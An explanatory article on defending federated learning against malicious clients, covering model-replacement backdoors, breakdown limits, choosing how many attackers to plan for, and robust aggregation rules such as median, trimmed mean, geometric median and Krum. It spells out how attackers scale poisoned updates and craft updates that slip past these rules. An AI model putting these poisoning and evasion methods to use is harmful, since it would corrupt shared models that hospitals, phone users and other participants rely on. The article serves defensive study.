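# Defending federated learning against malicious clients: robust aggregation compared with sequential model selection

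## Federated learning, malicious clients and backdoors

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Phones can jointly train a keyboard's next-word predictor without uploading what anyone types, and hospitals can train a shared model without pooling patient records. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends out only the changed model. This protects the owners' privacy, but it also prevents anyone else from checking what a client trained on, or whether it trained at all.

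### One round of federated averaging

A model is a long list of numbers, called its parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Suppose there are $n$ clients and a central server, and let $w_t$ be the parameters at the start of round $t$. The round runs as follows.

1. The server picks a random group of clients and sends each of them $w_t$.
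2. Each picked client $i$ makes a few training passes over its own data and ends with its own parameters $w_i$.
3. The client sends back $w_i$ or, equivalently, the difference $w_i - w_t$, which is its update.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving more weight to clients with more data, and the average becomes the starting point of the next round.

If client $i$ reports $m_i$ training examples and the picked clients report $m$ in total, the last step is

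$$w_{t+1} = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{m}\, w_i = w_t + \sum_i \frac{m_i}{m}\,(w_i - w_t).$$

Averaging the parameters of two models does not always give a sensible model. McMahan and colleagues tried it on two digit-recognition models and found that the average was bad when the two had started from different random parameters, but better than either original model on the full training set when they had started from the same ones. This is why, in step 1, every client starts the round from the same $w_t$.

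The average has no defence against a client that ignores the procedure. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one such client can make any weighted sum come out as any vector it likes. The proof takes one line. Let $v_i$ be the clients' updates and $\lambda_i$ their weights, and let client $a$ want the result $u$. It sends

$$v_a = \frac{1}{\lambda_a}\Big(u - \sum_{i \neq a} \lambda_i v_i\Big),$$

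and everything the others sent cancels. With ten equally weighted clients and a single parameter, if nine honest clients each send 1 and the attacker wants an average of −5, it sends −59. Choosing different weights does not help, unless the server already knows which client should get a weight of zero.

To hit $u$ exactly, the attacker must know what the other clients sent, which it can estimate once training has nearly converged. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) points out that the model then changes little from round to round, so a client can subtract its own contribution from the last global model to get a fair estimate of everyone else's. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a cruder attack, in which a client lies about $m_i$. If 99 clients hold 600 examples each and the hundredth claims 59,400,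 it gets half the total weight.

### Training in sequence

Clients can also take turns. In sequential federated learning, which Li and Lyu (2024), in *Sharp Bounds for Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, compare with the parallel kind, each round begins by drawing a random order of the clients. The first client trains from $w_t$ and passes its parameters to the second, which continues from there, and so on down the line. Nothing gets averaged. The model at the end of the round is whatever the last client hands over:

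$$w^{(0)} = w_t, \qquad w^{(j)} = \text{the result of client } j \text{ training from } w^{(j-1)}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w^{(n)}.$$

Training in a chain needs no central server, and Li and Lyu prove better convergence bounds for it than for parallel training when clients' data differ a lot. But the last line of the formula shows a serious security risk. A malicious client in the last position can discard the model it received and send another, which becomes the global model, without having to estimate anything or cancel other clients' contributions.

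Random ordering makes these opportunities less frequent but doesn't eliminate them. One malicious client among 100 goes last in about one round in a hundred, so over 500 rounds it has a better than 99% chance of going last at least once. A malicious client earlier in the order also does harm, because every later client starts from what it passed on.

Park, Quek and Seo (2025), in *Pigeon-SL*, measured this kind of damage in split learning, a method related to the chain. In split learning, each client runs only the first layers of the network and a server runs the rest. Their malicious clients sent the server mostly random noise in place of their layers' real output. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, four malicious clients out of 20 stopped an undefended chain from learning anything. On MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, an undefended chain still converged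 under the same attack with three malicious clients out of 12.

### Untargeted attacks and backdoors

Noise of this sort is an untargeted attack, meant to lower the model's accuracy in general or to stop training from converging. The model's owner will probably notice either effect.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs with a particular feature, the trigger, and is meant to go unnoticed because ordinary accuracy stays intact. The best-known example comes from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), in which the attacker wants an image classifier to label green cars as birds but classify everything else correctly, including other cars. The attacker takes 27 of the 30 pictures of green cars in CIFAR-10, relabels them "bird" and mixes them into every training batch with correctly labelled images, so that the model stays accurate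 on other inputs.

Here the trigger is a natural feature of the scene, so an innocent user who photographs a green car will set it off. Other backdoors use a pattern of pixels. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), malicious clients whiten a fixed pattern of 32 pixels in the corner of some training images and relabel those images "donut". A pixel trigger works on any picture, but someone has to edit the picture to set it off.

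Measuring a backdoor takes two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the output the attacker wants. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this backdoor accuracy, and measured it on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the three green-car images they had held back. Clean accuracy alone is nearly useless for finding the green-car backdoor, because CIFAR-10 has only 30 such images out of 60,000, and a model could get them all wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point. Attack success rate need not be zero in a clean model. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues stamped a pixel trigger on test images and counted how many the model classified as birds, a failed attack still scored 10%, because a tenth of the images really were birds.

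The word "Byzantine" has two meanings in this literature. In distributed computing, a Byzantine client may send anything at all, through fault or malice, so a client planting a backdoor is Byzantine. But several authors, including Bagdasaryan and colleagues, use "Byzantine attack" only for attempts to prevent convergence. A proof that training converges despite $f$ Byzantine clients covers every message those clients could send, but it still may not rule out a backdoor, because training can converge to a backdoored model.

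### Model replacement

An attacker who trains on relabelled green cars and otherwise follows the rules gets little out of federated averaging, at least when it acts alone. The honest majority dilutes its update, and later rounds wash out the rest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues got around this with model replacement. The attacker first trains a complete backdoored model $X$. It then enlarges the difference between $X$ and the current global model by exactly the factor that averaging will shrink it by. In the notation above, client $a$ sends

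$$w_a = w_t + \frac{m}{m_a}\,(X - w_t).$$

Putting this into the averaging formula gives

$$w_{t+1} = X + \sum_{i \neq a} \frac{m_i}{m}\,(w_i - w_t) \approx X,$$

where the last step holds because honest updates are small, or roughly cancel, once the model has nearly converged. This is Blanchard and colleagues' one-line proof again, minus the need to know what the others sent. With ten equal clients in the round the factor is 10. In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues it was 100, because their server moved the global model only part of the way towards the clients' average in each round. An attacker who does not know the right factor can raise it from round to round and watch how well the backdoor works in the model that comes back.

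A single malicious client, selected for one round, was enough to plant the backdoor. Attack success immediately rose to almost 100% and then declined gradually, and accuracy on the main task did not suffer. The same attack without scaling failed to plant the backdoor. When the attacker could return in later rounds, controlling 1% of the clients with scaling worked as well on CIFAR-10 as controlling 20% without it. The backdoor triggered by striped walls behind a car lasted longer than the one triggered by green cars. The authors suspect that honest clients' pictures resembled green cars more closely, so training on them overwrote that backdoor sooner.

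An update scaled to ten or a hundred times its natural size is conspicuous. However, an attacker can train $X$ to stay close to $w_t$, so that even the scaled update fits under a size limit, as *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes. Scaling also does not always help the attacker much. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), factors of 5 and 10 raised attack success only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy. In a chain, the last client already has all the weight, so its factor is 1 and it can send a backdoored model without scaling it.

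### When clients' data differ

Much of what follows depends on how similar the clients' datasets are. The datasets are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's data come from the same distribution, and non-IID when they come from different ones. McMahan and colleagues split the MNIST digit images both ways. For the IID version, they shuffled the images and gave each of 100 clients 600 of them, so every client had a representative sample of all ten digits. For the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit, divided them into 200 groups of 300 and gave each client two groups, so most clients had only two digits. With otherwise identical settings, one of their networks needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on the IID version and 229 on the non-IID version.

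They called the second split pathological, and it is extreme. Many later experiments draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution. The smaller the distribution's parameter, the more the clients differ.

An honest client with unusual data can look suspicious to a defence because its update points in a different direction from the others. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) warn in *ByzFL* that robust rules can discard such updates as outliers and slow training. Defences that test models have a similar problem, because a client that has only examples of the digits 3 and 8 cannot tell whether the model it receives still recognises a 5.

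### The usual threat model

A claim that a defence works is a claim about a particular attacker, and the assumptions vary more than the shared vocabulary suggests.

Most theoretical work assumes a very powerful attacker. Blanchard and colleagues let malicious clients collude and know the server's rule and every honest update. Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *FedSharp*, make the same assumptions for clients on a ring. In one of their attacks, the malicious clients behave honestly for the first 20 rounds, so past good behaviour is weak evidence that a client is honest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, closer to someone who has put malware on a few phones. The attacker controls those phones' data, training and outgoing messages and can change tactics between rounds, but cannot control the honest clients or the server's rule. A defence that withstands the stronger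 attacker should also withstand this one if both have the same aim, but this doesn't follow if the theory covers only sabotage and the malware plants backdoors.

The assumption that attackers cannot create fake identities seems the least secure. One person with many accounts (a Sybil attack) can exceed any limit $f$ on the number of malicious clients that a defence tolerates. Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr (2021), in *Basil*, rule this out by assuming that clients can authenticate the source of each message and that no attacker can create extra identities, as do Sinha and colleagues. This is reasonable for a dozen hospitals under contract, but much less plausible for an app that anyone can install. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that federated learning often places no restriction on who may join.

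Work on malicious clients normally assumes that the server, if there is one, applies its rule correctly. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists the server among the possible attackers, but no rule for combining updates would help against a dishonest server, because it could overwrite the model directly. Even a server trusted to apply the rule may not be allowed to read each client's update. Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, so it cannot inspect them individually.

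### Two kinds of defence

Researchers have defended against malicious clients in two broad ways. The first, robust aggregation, keeps the training loop but replaces the server's averaging step with a rule whose result a minority of bad updates cannot change much. Examples include the median and Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) describes the general approach and notes that most of these rules assume that fewer than half of the inputs are malicious.

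The second approach is to keep several candidate models, score them on data and discard the worse ones. In Basil, each client on a ring stores the latest models from several predecessors and continues training from the one that does best on the client's own data. Park and colleagues divide the clients into $f + 1$ groups, so that at least one group is free of malicious clients, train a separate model in each and keep the model with the lowest loss.

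"Sequential model selection" is a descriptive label for this second family, and a literature search for it will find little. Elkordy and colleagues write of "sequential, memory-assisted and performance-based criteria", Park and colleagues of cluster selection, and Sinha and colleagues of candidate sets and single-model selection. *FedGreed* (2025) uses the term "greedy client selection" for a method in which the server ranks models by loss on its own trusted data and then averages the best few. Its clients train in parallel, and it combines this family's scoring with the other family's averaging.

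## Deciding how many malicious clients to plan for

Nearly every defence in either family requires the operator to supply $f$, the largest number of malicious clients the defence should withstand. A trimmed mean discards the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values of each parameter before averaging, and Park and colleagues divide the clients into $f + 1$ groups. The operator rarely knows the true number and has to guess. Some guesses won't work with any rule.

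### The majority limit

Statisticians measure a rule's robustness by its breakdown point, the smallest share of inputs that an attacker must control to push the result arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is $1/n$ for the mean of $n$ numbers, since one extreme value is enough, and 1/2 for the median. *Breakdown and groups*, by P. L. Davies and U. Gather, gives 1/2 as the maximum for any translation-equivariant rule, meaning that adding the same amount to every input adds that amount to the output. The limit requires some such condition, because a rule that always returns zero never breaks down (*Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*).

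The limit comes from symmetry. Suppose a server receives ten numbers, five near 0 and five near 1,000,000. Either group could have come from the honest clients. A rule that uses only the numbers must return the same answer whichever group is honest, and no answer is close to both groups.

*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) proves the same limit for training, using two clients of which one is malicious. Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed to end within $\varepsilon$ of the honest client's best parameter value. Client 1's loss is lowest at $x_1$, and client 2 behaves exactly like an honest client whose loss is lowest at $x_2 = x_1 + 2\varepsilon + \delta$, for some positive $\delta$. The malicious client sends only what an honest client with different data would send, so the algorithm can't tell which client is honest. The result must lie within $\varepsilon$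 of $x_1$ if client 1 is honest, and within $\varepsilon$ of $x_2$ if client 2 is. These intervals don't overlap, so the guarantee fails in one of the two cases.

Outside information removes the symmetry. A server with reference data can test which group's model works, and a server that knows client 1 is honest can follow client 1. Some defences that use such information can therefore tolerate a malicious majority without contradicting the proof.

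### A lower limit when data differ

Half is too optimistic for non-IID data. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measured the disagreement between honest clients by their gradients. A client's gradient $\nabla L_i$ gives the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and training moves the other way. If $H$ is the set of honest clients and $\nabla L_H$ their average gradient, the assumption is that for all parameters

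$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla L_i - \nabla L_H\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla L_H\|^2.$$

$G$ covers disagreement that remains even where the average gradient is zero, and $B$ covers disagreement that grows with the average gradient. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}.$$

With $B = 0$ this is the old limit of one half. With $B^2 = 2$ it is a quarter.

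The proof again has two scenarios that the server cannot tell apart. One group of $f$ clients has its best model at one point, a second group of $f$ clients has its best model at another, and either group could be malicious. The remaining $n - 2f$ clients are honest in both scenarios, but their loss can be flatter the more the clients' data may differ, and a nearly flat loss gives almost no evidence about which group is honest.

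In an experiment on MNIST, Allouah and colleagues gave each client images of only one digit and added between one and nine malicious clients to ten honest ones. They tried four robust rules, each preceded by a step that averages every update with its nearest neighbours. All four failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. One digit per client is an extreme split, and the researchers say that tight values of $G$ and $B$ are difficult to find, so an operator usually can't calculate the limit for a real system. The operator should assume that the limit is at most one half and may be lower, depending on the data.

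### From the population to a single round

A robust rule handles only the clients that the server drew for the current round, and a random draw can be much worse than the population. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients, the chance that five or more of them are malicious is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{10-k} \approx 0.033.$$

That is about 3% of rounds, or 16 rounds in a training run of 500. So even a system with a comfortable honest majority will repeatedly produce batches that no rule of this kind can handle.

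Drawing more clients helps. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* includes a formula for how many are enough. Let $q = f/n$ be the malicious share of the population, $T$ the number of rounds and $p$ the desired probability that honest clients are in the majority every time. It suffices to draw

$$c = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(4q(1-q)\big)} \right\rceil + 2$$

clients per round, or all of them if there are fewer than $c$. The table applies both formulas, the second with 500 rounds and a probability of 99%.

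| Malicious share of a large population | Rounds with at least 5 malicious among 10 drawn | Clients to draw per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | under 0.001% | 10 |
| 10% | 0.16% | 26 |
| 20% | 3.3% | 57 |
| 30% | 15% | 143 |
| 45% | 50% | 2,431 |

The formula gives a conservative estimate of how many clients the server should draw per round. In an experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients per round, roughly half the number the formula gives.

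The draw also changes the $f$ that the operator must give the rule. With 15 malicious clients among 150, a round of 26 contains 2.6 of them on average. The same paper sets the rule to tolerate 11 in order to cover the worst round in 500. The rule is therefore set to tolerate 42% of a round's clients being malicious, although only 10% of all clients are.

In *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (AGSD), Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2024) observed the effect of drawing more malicious clients than honest ones. Their default setup has 100 clients, 45 of them malicious, and draws ten per round, so malicious clients outnumber honest ones in about a quarter of rounds. Attack success rose gradually over training and jumped in those rounds.

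Defences that rely on an honest majority did badly in this setting, though not in every case. With Multi-Krum, which averages several updates chosen by Krum, all four backdoors had a 100% success rate on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it held three of the four to between 3% and 29%, but the fourth reached 97%. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* reports similarly mixed results with 1,000 clients, 40% of them colluding, and ten selected per round. The median did badly but Krum still worked, even though five or more of the ten would be malicious in over a third of rounds. Selecting many malicious clients in a round therefore gives the attacker an opening, but whether the attack succeeds also depends on the aggregation rule and the task.

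### What a wrong estimate costs

An operator might respond by always planning for the worst case. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out what the operator loses by doing so. Here $f$ is the number of malicious clients the aggregation rule is set to tolerate, and $f_{\text{true}}$ is the actual number.

Setting $f$ too low can ruin training. Suppose there are ten clients and a trimmed mean discards the two highest and two lowest values. If seven honest clients send 1 and three malicious ones send 1,000,000, one of the huge values survives the trimming, and the average of the remaining six is about 167,000. Chen and colleagues proved that for any setting $f < f_{\text{true}}$, training diverges under some combination of rule, learning problem and attack. This doesn't mean that every rule fails, and some rules,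 such as the median, have no $f$ to set.

Setting $f$ too high has a milder cost, which comes from the definition of robustness itself. A rule $A$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for every group $S$ of $n - f$ inputs with average $\bar{x}_S$,

$$\|A(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2.$$

The result must stay close to the average of any group that might be the honest one, and $\kappa$ measures how close. Suppose $n - f$ clients send identical updates. The right-hand side is zero for that group, so the rule must return exactly that update, and the other $f$ clients have no influence. If those $f$ clients are honest and have unusual data, the model never learns from them.

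Chen and colleagues turned this into a lower bound. When $f \ge f_{\text{true}}$, there are problems on which the squared gradient cannot settle below

$$\frac{f\,G^2}{n - f - f_{\text{true}}},$$

however long training lasts. Here $G$ again bounds the disagreement between honest clients, this time with $B = 0$. They also proved an upper bound that grows in the same way, but with large constants, so the formula is better for comparing settings than for predicting an error.

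The experiments split CIFAR-10 among 16 clients and used a trimmed mean. The malicious clients sent random noise. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent, for clients with very different data (Dirichlet parameter 0.1) and with similar data (parameter 10).

| $f$ given to the rule | None malicious, different data | None malicious, similar data | Four malicious, different data | Four malicious, similar data |
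|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Guessing achieves 10% accuracy, so planning for one too few malicious clients ruined the model or nearly did. Overestimating lowered accuracy by two or three points when the clients had similar data, which seems acceptable for the added safety. When the clients had very different data and none were malicious, the highest setting lowered accuracy by 22 points. The attack was crude and the paper deals only with untargeted attacks, so the results don't show how a wrong $f$ affects a backdoor.

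### What share is realistic

Much of the literature on untargeted attacks assumes that 20% to 50% of clients are malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that the share in large production systems is far smaller. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. Buying that many would cost over $6 billion at the paper's estimate of about $25 each. An attacker who hijacked phones instead would have to evade Android's abuse checks and keep updating the malicious code because the app changes often, and anyone able to do that could make money more directly through bank fraud. The paper puts the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for attackers who can only corrupt the data on a phone, and 0.01% for attackers who control what the phone sends.

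In their experiments, robust rules and a simple limit on the size of each update both lost less than one percentage point of accuracy at these shares. They attribute the robustness mainly to sampling. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server draws 50 each round, 99.5% of rounds contain no malicious client.

Plain averaging did less well than the paper's phrase "highly robust" suggests. With 0.01% of clients sending manipulated updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. The accuracy reported for each attack is also the highest that the model reaches during training, which would hide any later damage.

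The paper covers only untargeted attacks, which is a bigger limitation for anyone worried about backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor under plain averaging with one malicious client in one round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and each round uses 50 clients, a malicious client is selected about once in 200 rounds. A small malicious share makes robust rules more effective, but it doesn't make it safe to go without one.

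Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the provider keeps fake accounts out, and later work has mostly challenged this assumption. *MPAF* (2022) accepts that hijacked phones will be few but argues that an attacker can add fake clients instead. These need no data, and each one pushes the global model towards a useless, randomly initialised one, much as in model replacement. With 10% fake clients and trimmed-mean aggregation, accuracy on Purchase fell by 32%. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) defends the same threat model by arguing that one laptop can imitate many phones with Android emulators. Neither paper shows that anyone could get enough fakes into Gboard. To hold a 20% share, an attacker needs one fake for every four honest clients, which means 250 million fakes for an app with a billion users but only 1,000 for one with 4,000.

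*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) argues that the two camps are describing different systems. This looks like the best resolution so far, though Houmansadr is an author of both papers. Gboard and Apple's Siri have protections against fake accounts, so the relevant threat is hijacked devices, at under 1% of clients. Applications built on third-party code may lack those protections and could face more than 10% fake clients. Cameras and home routers fall in between, because an attacker can buy access to devices that someone else has already hijacked. The attacker can also take real data from a few such devices, generate more with a generative model, and use it to craft stronger updates for the fake clients.

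Consortia of banks or hospitals have between two and about 100 members, all of whom take part in every round, so random sampling cannot raise or lower the malicious share in a given round. A single malicious member makes up 10% of a consortium of ten and puts a consortium of two past the majority limit. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely here because members are bound by contract, run professionally maintained software and risk criminal liability. They therefore tested only corrupted data, which had no effect even on plain averaging. Their argument that manipulated updates are unlikely is based on incentives, and it is weaker where one insider could act alone.

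A consortium can at least use Chen and colleagues' lower bound to see the effect of planning for more malicious members. With ten honest members, the bound is $0.11\,G^2$ when the rule allows for one malicious member, $0.25\,G^2$ for two and $0.67\,G^2$ for four. Hospitals with very different patients have a large $G$, so they have good reason to plan for one or two malicious members rather than the most the rule permits.

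## Replacing the average with medians, trimmed means and distance rules

A small example shows how the main rules for robust aggregation differ. Seven clients train a model with one parameter. Five are honest and send the updates 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The other two are malicious and both send 10. The plain average of all seven updates is 3.57.

### Median and trimmed mean

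The median of the seven updates is 1.1, the fourth value in order. If the malicious clients sent 10 million instead of 10, the median would still be 1.1, because it depends only on the order of the other values, not on how far away they are.

A real model has many parameters, and the coordinate-wise median handles each one separately. If $x_{i,k}$ is client $i$'s update to parameter $k$, the server returns the vector whose $k$-th entry is the median of $x_{1,k}, \dots, x_{n,k}$. The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. If $U_k$ is the set of values left once the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest are gone, then

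$$\text{trimmed mean}_k = \frac{1}{n - 2f}\sum_{i \in U_k} x_{i,k}.$$

With $f = 2$ it drops 0.8, 0.9 and both 10s, and the average of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 is again 1.1.

Both rules need $n \ge 2f + 1$, meaning that honest clients must outnumber malicious ones. Each entry of the result then lies between the lowest and highest honest values for that parameter, whatever the malicious clients send. Sorting $n$ values for each of $d$ parameters takes on the order of $d\,n \log n$ operations.

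Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy this protection costs. Suppose that each client holds $s$ examples, that the data are IID, and that the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. With the trimmed mean, the error in the learned parameters is then of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\left(\frac{f}{n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

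and they show that no algorithm can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The median has an extra term of $1/s$, which matters only when clients have few examples. With 100 clients, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.1, so ten malicious clients add about as much error as the randomness of the data does anyway. That is a small price, but the formula leaves out the number of parameters and assumes IID data, and both omissions matter.

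Non-IID data can make the median fail even when every client is honest. Suppose three clients each have data that bear on a different parameter, and they send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), but the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so a model updated with the median learns nothing. One remedy is to average each update with its neighbours before aggregating, as Allouah and colleagues did in their experiment.

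### Geometric median

The geometric median treats each client's update as a single point and looks for the place with the smallest total distance to all of them. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, apply it to the clients' whole models $w_i$, with a weight $\alpha_i$ for each client:

$$\text{geometric median} = \arg\min_z \sum_i \alpha_i \,\|z - w_i\|.$$

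For a single parameter and equal weights, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the seven clients again get 1.1. With more parameters, the two medians differ. The geometric median of the three honest updates above is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average.

No closed formula exists, so the server closes in on the answer by repeated averaging.

1. The server sends out its current guess $z$.
2. Each client computes the weight $\beta_i = \alpha_i / \max(\nu, \|z - w_i\|)$, where $\nu$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
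3. The server takes the average of the $w_i$ with weights $\beta_i$ as its next guess.

Distant models get small weights. In the seven-client example, starting from the plain average of 3.57, three repetitions give 2.24, 1.55 and 1.25, approaching 1.1. Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five repetitions were enough in practice and used three in their main experiments. The method therefore requires about three times as much communication as federated averaging.

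Every step of this design is a weighted average, so the server can run it through secure aggregation without seeing any individual model, which is an unusual advantage. But this works only if each client computes its own weight $\beta_i$ honestly. Pillutla and colleagues exclude clients that cheat at this stage from their threat model, and note that no procedure built only from secure averages can withstand them. To defend against a fully Byzantine client, the server has to see the models and compute the weights itself.

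The geometric median is robust only if malicious clients hold less than half of the total weight, which can differ from their share of the clients. Pillutla and colleagues set client $i$'s weight $\alpha_i$ in proportion to its number of examples. If a client overstates this number enough to hold more than half of the weight, the geometric median equals whatever that client sends. Weighting all clients equally prevents a client from gaining weight this way.

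The experiments used handwritten characters and lines from Shakespeare. When corrupted clients sent models chosen to reverse the average, plain averaging diverged in nearly every setting, but the geometric median still converged. When only those clients' data was corrupted, the geometric median helped a linear model but made little difference to the two neural networks.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Another approach is to return one of the updates unchanged, choosing one that has many others close by. Blanchard and colleagues begin with a version in which the server picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, which two colluding clients can defeat. In the example, if one sends 61 and the other sends 11, the average of all seven updates is 11. Since the average minimises the sum of squared distances, the server picks 11. The attack works because the distances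 are squared; with plain distances, the server would pick 1.1.

The server could examine every group of $n - f$ updates and keep the one whose updates are closest together. Blanchard and colleagues reject this because it takes too much computation. With 50 clients and $f = 10$, the server would have to check about 10 billion groups.

Their rule, Krum, is a compromise that ignores distant updates when it adds up the distances. (The name is that of a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.) The score of update $x_i$ is

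$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|x_i - x_j\|^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $x_i$, and the server returns the update with the lowest score. In the example each update has three neighbours. The scores are 0.14 for 0.8 and 1.2, and 0.06 for 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Each 10 has the other 10 at distance zero but needs two more neighbours, so its score is about 157. Krum therefore picks one of the middle three, and the paper breaks ties by client number.

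Krum needs $n \ge 2f + 3$, so seven clients are just enough for $f = 2$. Computing all the distances takes on the order of $n^2(d + \log n)$ operations. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly different Krum that discards only the $f$ furthest updates from each sum and needs only $f < n/2$. It is $(f, \kappa)$-robust, in the sense defined earlier, with

$$\kappa = 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n - 2f}\right).$$

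For the seven clients, $\kappa$ is 10. The honest updates have a variance of 0.02, so the guarantee allows a squared error of 0.2, or any result between about 0.55 and 1.45. Guarantees of this kind are usually loose, and here the rule actually picks 1.0.

Krum returns only one update, which wastes what the other honest clients learned. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead. Blanchard and colleagues first proposed running Krum repeatedly, removing the winner each time, and left open whether the server could score everyone once and average the $q$ updates with the lowest scores. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses this second version, which needs less computation. It gives the same requirement as for Krum, $n \ge 2f + 3$, and shows that a small change to the scores relaxes it to $f < n/2$. With $q = 3$, Multi-Krum returns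 exactly 1.0 for the seven clients.

### When the malicious updates look honest

Now suppose that the two malicious clients send 1.2 instead of 10.

| Rule | Malicious clients send 10 | Malicious clients send 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.57 | 1.06 |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean, $f = 2$ | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Geometric median | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Krum, $f = 2$ | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Multi-Krum, $f = 2$, $q = 3$ | 1.0 | 1.2 |

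The median is again off by 0.1, but an honest client also sent 1.2, so the seven numbers no longer show which of the three 1.2s came from malicious clients. Every robust rule in the table does worse than the plain average. Krum does worst because the three identical updates are at distance zero from each other and get the lowest scores.

An error of 0.1 can add up over many rounds, even though it is small compared with the spread of honest updates (0.8 to 1.2), because the malicious clients can push in the same direction every time. The variation among honest updates is random and largely cancels out.

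*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack in which colluding clients shift each parameter by some number of standard deviations of the honest updates, looking for the largest shift that goes unnoticed. For a rough estimate of the effect on the median, suppose that ten of 50 clients are malicious and that honest values follow a normal distribution. If all ten malicious values lie above the median, about 25 of the 40 honest values lie below it, which puts the median 0.32 standard deviations above the honest average. The attackers need only send values slightly higher than that, and more than a third of the honest values will still be higher than theirs. With 20 malicious clients out of 50, the median moves by almost one standard deviation.

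### Why the error grows with the model

A shift of a third of a standard deviation adds up when it affects a million parameters at once. Suppose that honest updates vary independently around their average with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each of $d$ parameters. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2d\sigma^2$. If a malicious client sends the honest average plus some displacement $v$, its squared distance from an honest update is about $d\sigma^2 + \|v\|^2$. So the malicious update is closer to the honest ones than they are to each other whenever

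$$\|v\| < \sigma\sqrt{d}.$$

With a million parameters, Krum will still select the attackers' update when $v$ is up to 1,000 standard deviations long. The attackers can move every parameter by up to one standard deviation, as in A Little Is Enough, or move a single parameter by up to 1,000.

In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) showed that an attacker can make a large change to one parameter while barely affecting the distance between whole updates. Small differences between honest updates, added up over a million parameters, outweigh the one large malicious difference. Existing distance-based rules therefore leave the attacker leeway that grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. They used this leeway to attack models trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training still converges, but a neural network's loss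 has many places where training can settle, and the attacker can steer it to a bad one.

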